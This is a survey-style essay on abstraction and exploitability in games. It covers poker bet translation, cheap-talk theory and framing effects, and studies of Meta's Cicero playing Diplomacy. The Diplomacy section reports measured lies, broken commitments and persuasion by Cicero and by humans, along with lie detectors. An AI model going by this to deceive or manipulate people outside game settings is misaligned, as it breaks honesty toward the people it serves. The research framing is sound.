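Ganzfried and Sandholm (2013), in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, proposed a formula that was less exploitable than earlier methods. If the opponent bets x and the nearest listed bets are A and B, all as fractions of the pot, the program treats the bet as A with probability

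f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x)).

For example, if the opponent bets 100 into a pot of 500 and the nearest options are no bet and a quarter of the pot, f(0.2) is 1/6, so the program treats the bet as no bet one time in six. They also found that adding suboptimal bets to a program's list and removing optimal ones could improve the program, which is another reason not to judge a list by its individual entries.

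Claudico, a program that used this formula, played 80,000 hands against four leading professionals in 2015. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015), by one of its developers, describes a hand in which a human raised by slightly less than the smallest raise on Claudico's list. The formula had about a 3% chance of treating the raise as a call, and it did. Claudico's count of its own chips in the pot was then far too low, and it later folded a strong hand after committing three quarters of its chips. Ganzfried argues that a better formula would not have solved the problem, because any list short enough for the game to be solved has gaps between its entries.

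These mistakes differ from the plea example because Claudico's strategy could not distinguish the actual raise from the one it substituted. The seller does distinguish a plea from a plain offer, and only the analyst merges them, by giving both the same intent. A language agent can have either weakness. The strategy component built by He and colleagues is closer to Claudico, since it receives only the labels.

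### Measuring exploitability outside the abstraction

Computing an exact best response in no-limit Texas hold'em was infeasible, so for years researchers mostly compared programs by their match results. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response (LBR), a substitute that needs little computation. LBR requires access to the tested program's strategy, but it can make bets that the program's designers left out of the abstract game.

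LBR keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 hands the program might hold and updates these probabilities after each of the program's actions. For each bet it considers, it calculates how often the program would fold and how often its own cards would win if nobody bet again. It then takes the most profitable option. Its winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, like the results of Anthony and colleagues' exploiters in Diplomacy.

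Lisý and Bowling tested four programs built for the annual computer poker competition, including those that came second and third in 2016. Each could lose more than 3.18 big blinds per hand, while a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75. The top three programs of 2016 had finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of each other, so the competition had measured small differences between programs that all had the same kind of large weakness.

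Most of the loss came from grouping cards. LBR could win most of it with just four options, which were to fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in. To look at the effect of the bet list alone, Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but knew only those four options. Its results show how far apart abstract and full exploitability can be:

| Opponent's options | Opponent's winnings, in thousandths of a big blind per hand |
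|---|---|
| The program's own four options, exact best response | 90 |
| 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, LBR | 2,403 |
| The same, against soft translation | 1,981 |

LBR needed few additional bets. It still won 1,849 when the smallest legal bet and bets of two, four and eight times the pot replaced the pot-sized bet.

The same experiments also show that a weak search can underestimate exploitability. When LBR could use only the program's own four options, it lost 536 per hand, even though an exact best response would have won 90. Against one of the competition programs, it won 619 when it could choose from 56 bet sizes throughout the hand, but 5,062 when it could use them only in the last two rounds. LBR looks only one action ahead, so it tended to bet too much too early, whereas the extra options could not have hurt a true best responder.

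### Solving again after an unexpected bet

Poker researchers have largely given up on translation. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes abstraction-based methods as mostly obsolete and soft translation as a badly inadequate fix. The alternative is to calculate a new response to the opponent's actual bet. If a program's list of bets includes $100 and the opponent bets $101, the program adds $101 to the game and solves the rest of the hand again.

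In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) developed this technique for Libratus, the first program to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The technique uses the abstract game to estimate what each player could have earned elsewhere, and these estimates can be accurate even when the abstract strategy is poor. In a smaller poker game, they used an abstraction 0.02% of the size of the full game. From it they estimated that the second player would win 35 thousandths of a big blind per hand in equilibrium, close to the true figure of 37. Checking only this estimate would not have revealed that a best response could win 112 from the first player's abstract strategy, 75 more than from an equilibrium strategy.

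A language agent could in principle add an unexpected message to its abstract game and solve the game again, as poker programs do with an unexpected bet. Cicero already does part of this when it recomputes its plan after each message. But the rules of poker determine exactly how a bet of $101 changes the pot, whereas adding a message to a dialogue game requires estimating how it changes the other player's replies and everyone's payoffs. If a language model estimates these effects, its errors enter the solution.

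Solving again also makes exploitability harder to measure, because the strategy no longer exists as a complete table. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) compares several such methods in large games by playing them against each other and reporting each method's worst result. The paper calls this measure "a very limited approximation of exploitability".

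### Error bounds, and why free text falls outside them

Some theorems limit how much more exploitable strategies can be in the full game than in the abstract game. Suppose no player can gain more than ε′ by deviating from a solution of the abstract game. Kroer and Sandholm (2018) prove in *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds* that if the players carry this solution over to the full game, no player there can gain more than ε′ plus terms for the differences between the two games. The results hold for any number of players and for payoffs that don't sum to zero, so they could apply to bargaining.

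The theorem requires the following:

- Every decision point and action in the full game has a counterpart in the abstract game, as do the endings they lead to.
- Where several decision points share a counterpart, a player gives each abstract action the same total probability at all of them.
- The abstract game never returns to a decision point that it has already passed.

The error terms then depend on how much corresponding endings differ in payoff and in the probability of being reached.

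A labeller matches some messages in the full game to intents in the abstract game, but it may have no suitable intent for an unusual message. The rule that play must never return to an earlier decision point is easy to satisfy if the abstract game records the whole sequence of intents, as Xu and colleagues' Werewolf game does. An abstract game that recorded only the latest intent could break this rule, because two counter-offers in a row would lead back to the same decision point.

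Most language agents fail the requirement to behave the same way at all decision points that map to the same point in the abstract game. The seller in the plea example accepts 30% of plain low offers and 80% of pleas, though both lead to the same point in the abstract game. If the seller accepted 30% regardless of wording, pleading would gain the buyer nothing and the abstract score of 0 would be correct. The abstraction can safely omit a difference in wording if the agent ignores it too and it doesn't change the payoffs.

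An agent whose strategy depends only on intents, such as He and colleagues' agent, meets this requirement more easily, but payoffs can still differ among messages with the same intent, as with the free delivery in the television sale. Nobody has measured how large these differences are in the systems described so far. The probabilities are also uncertain, because Gemp and colleagues used only a few seeds per instruction, which gives little evidence of how often the generator would produce each kind of message.

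Even when the requirements hold, the error terms depend on the players' strategies, including the best response in the full game, which an analyst of free text can't compute. To remove this dependence, Kroer and Sandholm assume that the differences in probability come only from chance, not from the other players' behaviour. Their earlier paper, *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2014), sets a stricter condition. When an abstraction merges two decision points, each ending that follows one must match an ending that follows the other, with the same abstract actions by the other players along the way. They acknowledge that the best abstractions in practical poker programs do not satisfy this condition.

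Similar payoffs alone are not enough, as one of their counterexamples shows. A coin flip sends player 1 to a left or a right branch, where player 1 chooses between two actions. Player 2 knows the branch and rewards one action on the left and the other on the right. If player 1 also knows the branch, it can earn v every time. If the abstraction merges the two branches, player 1 can't tell which action player 2 will reward and earns v/2 on average, whichever it chooses. This loss occurs even when the payoffs at corresponding endings are identical. Yang and colleagues' ε-bisimilarity avoids this problem because it also compares what happens next.

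*Discretization of Continuous Action Spaces in Extensive-Form Games* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2015) also gives bounds for dividing a continuous range of actions into steps. These bounds might cover the prices in a negotiation, but not the wording of the messages.

Another approach is to look for guarantees that don't require examining the whole game. *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) shows that such guarantees are possible for games that a program can access only by playing them. For free text, a guarantee would need a reliable limit on the payoff from untested messages. Sometimes the game's payoffs provide one. In the plea example, the buyer can't get more than 8 from any deal, so even a message that the seller always accepted would gain the buyer at most 3.5 over the current 4.5. This limit requires no testing of pleas, but it's nearly twice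 the actual gain of 1.9, and it holds only if the two prices are all there is to bargain over.

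## When wording should matter: theories of cheap talk and of preferences over descriptions

A buyer's plea doesn't itself change the price, so a seller who cares only about money has no obvious reason to respond to it. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they are free to send, bind nobody and affect payoffs only through the listener's response. The theory of cheap talk is the best argument for a small intent set. In a standard example, rational players can tell apart at most three classes of message, however many sentences their language contains. But this result assumes that the players are in equilibrium and care only about outcomes, and wording can matter when either assumption fails.

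### Meaning that comes from use

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco, a company that must offer her one of two jobs. The demanding job suits high ability and the undemanding one suits low ability. Both sides want a good match, so Sally tells the truth and Rayco believes her. Saying "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low would also be an equilibrium, as long as Rayco understood the code. The choice of words is arbitrary, and an analyst of either equilibrium needs only two intents.

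There is also an equilibrium in which Rayco ignores everything Sally says, so she may as well babble. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium like this. If Sally wants the demanding job regardless of her ability, Rayco can't learn anything from cheap talk, because a low-ability Sally would say whatever a high-ability Sally would.

### At most three classes of message

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that when the players' interests partly conflict, the sender in equilibrium reveals only which of several intervals their private information falls in.

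Suppose that Sally's ability t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that Rayco chooses how demanding her work will be, y. Rayco loses (y − t)². Sally loses (y − t − 0.05)², so she wants slightly more demanding work than Rayco would give her if it knew her ability. Rayco can't rely on precise claims, because Sally would add 0.05 to her true ability, Rayco would learn to subtract 0.05, and Sally would then add 0.10. Vague claims can work because even the smallest exaggeration available to her may raise y so much that she prefers to tell the truth.

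Rayco's best reply to a vague claim is the midpoint of the interval it stands for. If Sally's ability is on the boundary between two intervals, she must be indifferent between the two replies. Her ideal reply, 0.05 above the boundary, must therefore be halfway between them. This makes each interval wider than the one below it by 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. With three intervals, the widths are w, w + 0.2 and w + 0.4, which add up to 1 if w is about 0.133. Four intervals would need a total width of more than 1.2, so they don't fit.

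| Sally's ability | Rayco's reply |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

Any two of Sally's sentences that get the same reply from Rayco are interchangeable. Rayco has only three replies, so three intents are enough, even if Sally knows millions of sentences. Rayco's average loss is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if it learned nothing.

The maximum number of classes depends on how much the players' interests conflict. Lowering the bias from 0.05 to 0.01 would allow up to seven classes. Raising it to 0.1 would allow at most two, and at 0.25 or above only babbling remains. By this reasoning, a negotiation between near-opponents needs fewer intents than a conversation between near-allies.

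### Sentences that nobody was expected to use

An equilibrium must specify a reply to every possible message, including messages that nobody sends. In the three-class equilibrium, Rayco can treat any unfamiliar sentence as if it belonged to one of the three classes. Farrell (1993) argued in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* that this can be implausible when the players share a language, because they would understand a new sentence by its literal meaning.

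He called an unused message a neologism. Suppose it means "my type is in K", where K is some set of types, such as a range of abilities. The neologism is credible if

- every type in K strictly prefers the listener's reply when the listener believes the message, and
- no type outside K would gain by sending it.

An equilibrium is neologism-proof if no credible neologism exists.

The three-class equilibrium fails this test. Suppose Sally says, "My ability is above 0.756." If Rayco believes her, it replies with 0.878, the midpoint of that range. Sally prefers this to 0.733 exactly when her ability is above 0.756, so the claim is credible. If her ability is 0.9, the new sentence cuts her loss by about 0.042. In an abstract game with only three intents, her measured gain from deviating would be 0.

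Adding a fourth intent doesn't solve the problem, because four classes can't form an equilibrium. Rayco would realise that the old top message now came only from abilities between 0.467 and 0.756, and would lower its reply to 0.611. The lower reply would attract some lower-ability Sallys, and the boundaries would shift again. Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, note that this type of example has no neologism-proof equilibrium.

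Lai and Lim also tested neologisms in the laboratory. In one game, a sender knew which of two equally likely types they were, and a receiver chose an action. If the receiver learned the type and responded optimally, the sender earned 20 points and the receiver 30. If the receiver learned nothing, the best response was a safe action that gave the sender 30 and the receiver 20. When senders could only claim to be one type or the other, 66% of rounds ended with a truthful message and the receiver's best reply to it. When senders could also say "I won't tell you", that share fell to 21%, and each type of sender used the new message 45% of the time. Farrell and Rabin had argued that full disclosure in a similar game could survive only if the listener misunderstood such a refusal.

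In a second game, only one type of sender preferred the safe action. Saying "I won't tell you" would therefore have given that type away, so the neologism was not credible. Adding it lowered the rate of truthful messages with best replies from 55% to 39%, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only four groups of ten people for each version, the test could easily have missed a real effect. However, receivers took the right action, regardless of the message, 51% of the time with the neologism and 55% without it. Adding the neologism changed the results much more when both types had a reason to use it.

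### Payoffs that depend on the description

Cheap-talk theory assigns payoffs to outcomes, whereas *Language-based Games* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2013) assigns them to situations, which are complete lists of the true statements in a fixed language. A player can prefer one state of affairs to another only if that language can express the difference. If the language describes only the players' moves, the result is an ordinary game.

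In one of their examples, Bob wants to propose to Alice, but only as a surprise. He gets 1 if he proposes when she doesn't expect it, or holds back when she does, and 0 otherwise. Suppose Alice knows Bob's strategy, and "expecting" a proposal means being certain of it. If Bob is sure to propose, Alice expects it, so he would do better to hold back. If there is any chance that he won't propose, she isn't certain, so he does best by proposing for sure. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium. If Bob proposes with probability 0.99, he can gain only 0.01 by deviating while Alice's expectations stay fixed, but if he proposes with certainty, he can gain 1. NashConv can therefore get arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it, and a tiny change in strategy can then raise it to 1.

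A coarse language can also justify merging messages. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, consider a shopper who understands the difference between $59.98 and $59.99 but whose preferences distinguish only ranges of prices. An analyst could safely merge those two prices, but not $59.99 and $60, which are also a cent apart, so rounding to the nearest dollar would wrongly merge $59.99 with $60.

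Much of the evidence for such preferences comes from experiments in which people face the same choice under different descriptions. For *The power of moral words*, Capraro and Vanzo (2019) had 567 people play an extreme dictator game, in which one player alone decides which of the two gets $0.50 and which gets nothing. The researchers described the options with six different words, and people chose the generous option less often when it was to "boost" the recipient than when it was to "donate".

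Some framing effects are very large. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a hypothetical disease expected to kill 600 people. When the options were described as saving 200 people for certain or taking a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. When the same options were described as 400 certain deaths or a two-in-three chance that all 600 would die, only 22% chose the certain option.

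One way to include wording in a game is to give each action a moral value as well as a monetary one. Capraro and colleagues review several models of this kind, including

uᵢ(a) = vᵢ(πᵢ(a)) + μᵢPᵢ(a),

where πᵢ(a) is the money player i gets from action a, vᵢ is how much the player values that money, Pᵢ(a) is how right the action seems, and μᵢ is how much the player cares about doing right. Suppose somebody offers you $2 out of $10, and refusing leaves both of you with nothing. People refuse more often when the option is to "reject the proposer's offer" than when it is to "reduce the proposer's payoff". If the first description makes refusing feel as good as getting $3 and the second only as good as getting $1, you should refuse in the first case and accept in the second, though the money is the same.

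Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence*, tried to reduce wording to a number. They collected 61 sets of instructions for dictator games and asked GPT-4 to rate from 1 to 7 how positive it would seem to keep everything, give half or give everything away. The difference between the scores for giving and keeping helped explain how much people gave. An analyst could attach such a score to each intent, but messages with the same score could still differ in other ways that matter.

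Researchers chose the wording in most of these experiments, but in a negotiation the players choose it. In *Playing with words*, Capraro, Vanzo and Cabrales (2022) let recipients in the extreme dictator game choose among the six descriptions, and a significant share chose one that was likely to earn them more. Recipients have no moves in the ordinary version, so choosing the words gives them a profitable strategy that an analysis of the money alone would miss.

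### Choosing the framing along with the information

Wording can also change what listeners believe. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people played a prisoner's dilemma called either the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game". The name affected how they played, apparently by changing their beliefs about each other. This explanation works less well for the dictator game, where the other player has no actions to predict, so wording probably affects both beliefs and preferences.

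Dütting and colleagues add framing to Bayesian persuasion, the setting of the professor who recommends students to an employer. The sender chooses a framing, such as a slogan or a style of argument, before learning the facts. The framing determines the receiver's initial belief, perhaps irrationally. The sender's signalling policy then works as in the standard model, and the receiver updates that belief by Bayes' rule.

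In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants convictions, a judge wants correct verdicts, and 33% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor recommends convicting all the guilty defendants and half of the innocent ones. (The paper swaps guilty and innocent here, but its figures fit this version.) If the judge also starts from 33%, the probability that a defendant is guilty given a recommendation to convict is 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.335), or about 0.496, so the judge acquits everyone. If a more persuasive style raises the judge's initial belief to one-third, that probability becomes 0.5. The judge is then indifferent and, by the usual assumption, follows the recommendation. The prosecutor's intent is to recommend conviction in both cases, but raising the judge's initial belief by a third of a percentage point raises the conviction rate from zero to 66.5%.

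Dütting and colleagues prove that, when the signalling policy is fixed, such jumps occur for almost all payoffs if the policy includes a signal that can occur whatever the facts are. An analyst who uses a language model to simulate the listener could therefore misjudge the listener's belief only slightly and still get the sender's payoff badly wrong. Finding the best framing for a fixed policy is also NP-hard, even when the belief each framing produces is known exactly.

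If the sender can choose the policy and the framing together, however, small errors in the predicted belief cause only small losses. In the example, the prosecutor could leave the judge's belief at 33% and recommend convicting about 49% of the innocent defendants instead of half, which would secure convictions in 66% of cases without any framing. Persuasive language that raised the belief to one-third would add only half a percentage point, but language that raised it to 40% would allow the prosecutor to secure convictions in 78% of cases. A well-chosen strategy over intents can therefore make up for a small effect of wording, but not for a large one.

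Dütting and colleagues applied the joint approach to an invented clothing brand, using GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. Language models suggested slogans and estimated what customers would believe after reading them, and a solver calculated the best discount policy. The model then used the solver's result for each slogan to improve the next one. This makes wording part of the search, whereas Cicero's planner fixed the intent before the generator wrote any text.

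### When an intent set is sufficient

An intent set is sufficient if listeners' replies and everyone's payoffs depend on a message only through its intent. More precisely, let m and m′ be two messages with the same intent, h the conversation so far and z a possible continuation. For every h and z, and whatever the sender plans to do next, a sufficient intent set requires

P(z | h, m) = P(z | h, m′) and uᵢ(h, m, z) = uᵢ(h, m′, z) for every player i.

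This is ε-bisimilarity with ε = 0, applied to every player's payoff. Suppose also that every message has an intent and that the generator always writes a message that fits the intent it receives. An opponent who can write anything could then replace each message with the generator's version and earn the same payoff, so full and abstract exploitability would be equal. If the condition holds only approximately, any limit on the gap between them depends on error bounds like those from poker.

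The condition is stricter than necessary for an exploitability score. For example, merging rude and polite offers does no harm if rude offers always do worse and the generator writes only polite ones, because a best responder wouldn't choose to be rude.

Both equations can fail in games between language agents. Payoffs can depend on wording when a language model assigns them, as in Gemp and colleagues' games, so messages in those games are not strictly cheap talk.

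The agents' replies are a more general problem, because a language model calculates the probability of each next token from all the tokens before it and has no step that replaces a message with its intent. Adding "please" changes the input and will usually change the probabilities at least slightly. Training on human text also tends to make the model respond to such differences, because people answer pleas, jokes and insults differently and the model learns to predict their answers. Even a slight change can reverse the decision of an agent that always takes the more likely of two options. Raising the probability of acceptance from 0.49 to 0.51 would change its reply from refusal to acceptance.

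Equilibrium reasoning suggests that pleas should stop working once every buyer uses them, since they no longer carry any information about the buyer. A person who sells regularly might notice this and stop giving in, but a language model with fixed weights and no memory of earlier sales will keep responding to pleas in the same way.

An agent can still meet the condition on replies. For instance, it does so if an ordinary program accepts or refuses offers by price alone, the language model only writes the answer, and the other side reacts only to the decision. If the agent makes its decisions from the text, researchers have to test the condition by changing the words while keeping the offer fixed.

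## What recorded human games show about the content that intent labels drop

Recorded games show how much of what people write is about something other than moves, and whether players who write such things do better. They can't show whether wording matters, because nobody in them changed the words while keeping the offer fixed. In one collection of Diplomacy messages, half contain no intended move. When copies of Cicero played each other, reducing their messages to moves made no measurable difference, but people were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people to change their orders.

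### Turning messages into moves

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested whether Cicero wins through its messages or its moves. To compare what players said with what they did, the team labelled messages from human games with abstract meaning representation (AMR), which turns a sentence into a graph of concepts and their roles. They added concepts for Diplomacy, such as allying and betraying, and annotated only content relevant to play. The annotators could see who wrote each message, the season and the positions on the board.

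| Annotation | Utterances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Empty, no intended move | 4,412 | 49.7% |
| Some details missing | 3,306 | 37.2% |
| Agreement, but not to what | 562 | 6.3% |
| Complete | 598 | 6.7% |

"Lemme think about your idea" gets an empty annotation. "Just bumping Bulgaria from Romania" gets an incomplete one because the message omits whose unit is moving. Players can leave out such details because the recipient sees the same map.

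AMR labels leave half the messages blank because they record only what a message states, which also makes them easier to check. Cicero's own intents would miss less, because its labeller uses the whole conversation and gives even "Lemme think about your idea" a label.

Wongkamjan and colleagues then trained a parser to do the labelling and scored it with SMATCH, which measures the overlap between two meaning graphs on a scale from 0 to 100. A standard parser scored 22.8, and training on the Diplomacy annotations raised this to 61.9. Adding each message's sender and recipient to the input, replacing pronouns with country names and spelling out abbreviations raised it to 66.6, but the parser still makes many mistakes.

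### Measuring broken commitments and persuasion

With the parser, the researchers could compare the orders in a message with the orders that players planned before the talks and the orders they finally submitted. Let Pⱼ be the orders that player j planned beforehand, and let Fᵢ and Fⱼ be the two players' final orders. If player i promises j to carry out an order a, then

broken commitment = 1 if a ∉ Fᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

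If i instead suggests that j carry out a, then

persuasion = 1 if a ∈ Fⱼ and a ∉ Pⱼ, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose Germany plans to move a fleet to the North Sea, and England suggests Sweden instead. If Germany goes to Sweden, England has persuaded it. If Germany agrees to go to Sweden but attacks Norway, Germany has broken a commitment.

Neither measure accounts for motives. Germany might break its promise because a new threat came up, or go to Sweden because Russia had suggested it too. The persuasion measure also misses appeals that stop a player from abandoning a plan.

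### Copies of Cicero talking to each other

Wongkamjan and colleagues first ran 180 games among copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and the other four played in silence. There were 60 games for each of three kinds of message:

- Cicero's ordinary messages,
- only the game actions that the parser could extract, and
- random messages from old games, matched by sender, recipient and year.

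Move-only messages did best, but they added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing as France instead of Russia, the median power, added 2.8 supply centres.

Ordinary messages didn't clearly beat move-only messages, which is evidence against the importance of wording. Ordinary messages also contain everything else that Cicero writes, so they should have done better if the rest mattered much. But move-only messages didn't clearly beat random ones either. This suggests that messages of any kind have little effect between copies of Cicero, and it doesn't show that moves matter more than the rest of a message.

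Cicero also responds to messages in an unusual way. In Bakhtin and colleagues' simulations, sending more messages worked far better against agents that imitate people than against copies of Cicero. If a message's wording sways people or other agents but not Cicero, games between copies of Cicero can't show it.

The senders weren't looking for such weaknesses either, so they would have found an unusually effective phrase mostly by accident. The interval is also consistent with a moderate effect. With 34 supply centres on the board, the average player can hold at most 4.9, and 0.9 is nearly a fifth of that.

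### Games between people and Cicero

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games with two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the other seats. Before each round of talks, the human players entered their planned moves. They marked every message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and every message they received as true or a lie. Unlike the people in Cicero's league games, they knew a computer was playing.

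Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. They held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good. *Democratizing Diplomacy* takes these findings as a sign that special training in communication may matter less than people thought. That may be true for winning games like these, but a winning record is weak evidence about weaknesses that no opponent tried to find.

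The next table gives persuasion as a share of attempts and broken commitments as a share of messages.

| Sender | Recipient | Successful persuasion | Broken commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Cicero | Person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Person | Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People and Cicero both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages. People succeeded in 21.1% of roughly 180 attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of roughly 560. With that many attempts, the difference is probably not due to chance. Every attempt is the same kind of act, a suggested order, so an analyst who recorded only the kind of act would miss whatever made people more successful. People may have worded their suggestions better, suggested better moves, or trusted each other more because they could tell who was human. By the end of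 a game, their guesses about which players were Cicero had an average F-score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.81.

Cicero adopted suggestions from people only slightly more often than suggestions from copies of itself, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Whatever made people persuasive to each other had little effect on Cicero.

The human players admitted lying 273 times to Cicero and 45 times to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these lies as 3.7% and 0.6% of all messages that people sent, which exaggerates the contrast because people wrote to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other. The admitted lies make up about 5.3% of people's messages to Cicero and 2.0% of their messages to each other. The researchers suggest that people lied more to Cicero because they believed it wouldn't hold a grudge.

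People were also more suspicious of Cicero, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies compared with 7.1% of messages from other people, even though the detector found that Cicero broke fewer commitments. Their suspicions were rarely right, and in messages between people, recipients correctly identified only five lies.

### What the detector misses

To check the detector, experts labelled 4,792 messages and found 28 lies. The detector caught 20 of them and flagged 19 other messages, for a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.71. For persuasion, precision was 0.81 and recall 0.72. Since about half of the flagged commitments weren't lies, the differences in the last column of the table could partly reflect differences in how often the parser misreads messages from people and from Cicero. In one false alarm, Italy promised to retreat to Budapest if it lost Serbia, and the parser turned this into a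 promise to move to Serbia.

Other errors would remain even with a perfect parser. In one game, Cicero, playing Turkey, proposed an alliance to Italy, a human player. Italy answered "Of course!", asked Turkey not to build too many fleets and offered to work together against Austria. This was a deception. AMR has a concept for alliances, but the detector couldn't catch the lie because it compares promised orders with submitted ones, and Italy hadn't promised any particular order. Cicero's kind of intent could at least reflect such a promise indirectly, as friendlier predicted moves.

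Players' own lie labels overlap very little with the experts' judgments. In a sample of 1,611 messages from people, the senders marked 75 as lies, and the experts agreed on only three. The experts also found 13 lies among messages that the senders hadn't marked. Some of these senders may have changed their minds. One player wrote that England was holding London, marked the message as true, and then moved the army to Edinburgh.

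### Lies about something other than moves

In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) had people play twelve games of Diplomacy and mark their own lies as they played. The players marked 842 of 17,289 messages, or about 5%. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) later sorted these lies by keyword in *Should I Trust You?*. They classed only 286, about a third, as lies about moves, based on words such as "support", "attack" and "convoy". Small groups covered false professions of trust, false excuses and withheld information, while 459 lies, including "I can settle for survival. Deal.", were classed as "other".

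The keyword test is crude. It misses lies about moves that contain none of the keywords, such as a false "yes" to a proposed move, so the true share could be well above a third.

The same paper presents a detector for proposals that are too good to be true. Suppose player j proposes that player i make the moves âᵢ and promises to make the moves âⱼ. Let aᵢ be what i would otherwise do, aⱼ what j might do instead of keeping the promise, and u a player's expected score according to Cicero's value function. The detector calculates three quantities:

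- Bait = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, âⱼ), what i gains by going along if j is honest.
- Switch = uᵢ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(âᵢ, aⱼ), what i loses if j breaks the promise.
- Edge = uⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ) − uⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ), what j gains from i's cooperation while breaking the promise.

In one lie that the detector identified, Austria offered to support another player into Kiel in return for support into Bulgaria. The offer is attractive if Austria means it, but if it doesn't, the other player helps Austria and gets nothing in return. A small neural network combines the three values with an embedding of the message to predict whether the message is a lie.

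The test set had 1,000 messages, including 80 lies. The detector caught 19 lies with one false alarm, for a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.238. Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to judge the messages, had a recall of 0.551 but flagged 45.5% of all messages. Its precision was 0.095, hardly better than the 0.08 expected from flagging at random.

Of the 61 lies the detector missed, 41 contained no proposal that the parser could represent, and none of those 41 was in the category of lies about moves. Correcting the parser's errors in the other 20 by hand raised recall only to 0.300. The three formulas therefore had no input for about half of the 80 lies. The message embedding could in principle have captured signs of some of these lies in their wording, but the network had fewer than 2,000 training messages.

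The researchers also ran the detector on the much larger collection of games that Meta used for Cicero, where its precision was 0.727. Reviewers checked the flagged messages by comparing the sender's promises with their final orders, so this test could confirm only lies about moves.

### Apologies, compliments and advice

Most messages that don't mention moves aren't lies. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* uses a language model to label eight tactics in about 4,000 games between people, and compares them with how many supply centres each player gained or lost in a year. Talk about moves had the highest correlation with gains (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20), apologies (0.18), compliments (0.15) and reassurance (0.15).

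The order changes when the comparison is between using a tactic and not using it. The difference in gains was then 0.38 standard deviations each for apologies and compliments and 0.35 for rapport, but only 0.28 for talk about moves.

All of these associations are fairly weak. Models that received the tactics as input predicted success with about 61% accuracy, compared with 50% for a simple baseline. Success could also lead to the tactics, since a player who has just taken a city has reason to compliment an ally who helped or apologise to the neighbour who lost it. Players who write more also use more of every tactic. The paper includes an analysis that adjusts for this, but the adjustment can't show that the apologies caused the gains.

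A better test would be to let Cicero send people only information about moves and see whether it still wins. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned five to ten such games as a follow-up to their 24. The closest existing experiment is in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024), where Cicero advised 41 people in twelve games. Every turn, the software randomly gave each player suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither.

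Players gained the most when they got both suggested moves and suggested messages. Moves alone helped slightly, while messages alone were associated with worse results. Messages may therefore add something to a good plan but be of little use without one. This is weak evidence because it comes from only twelve games, and players rarely sent the suggested text. Beginners accepted 6.3% of the messages and 32.6% of the moves, while experienced players accepted 3.4% of the messages and 6.4% of the moves. Players may have gotten some of the benefit from reading the suggestions, for instance by learning whom to contact.

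In one game, Italy had captured Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it. Cicero suggested making excuses to Russia. Italy's player ignored the suggestion, asked Turkey for support and kept Warsaw.

### Answers under cross-examination

Researchers can compare a Diplomacy player's words with the player's orders, but courtroom testimony has no such record of actions, so Zheng, Li and Beaver (2026), in *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, label each answer by its effect on the witness's side. They collected 3,325 question-and-answer pairs from cross-examinations in three American trials, including those of O.J. Simpson and the Enron executives. Three annotators labelled about 800 turns.

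The first label records what the answer commits the witness to. A beneficial commitment scores 1, a neutral one 0.5, a failure to answer −0.5 and a detrimental one −1. The annotators also judged whether the answer was irrelevant, unclear or implausible, and whether it contradicted earlier testimony. An evasive manner reduces the value of a helpful answer but softens the damage from a harmful one. For example, one expert witness made a damaging admission in roundabout language when a prosecutor asked how many courts had refused to accept him as an expert. He said that one case had rejected "a line of testimony" that would have built on his own.

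The scheme has four types of commitment and four yes-or-no judgments, which combine into 64 possible labels. A set of intents can therefore include some information about a message's manner and still be small enough for a solver.

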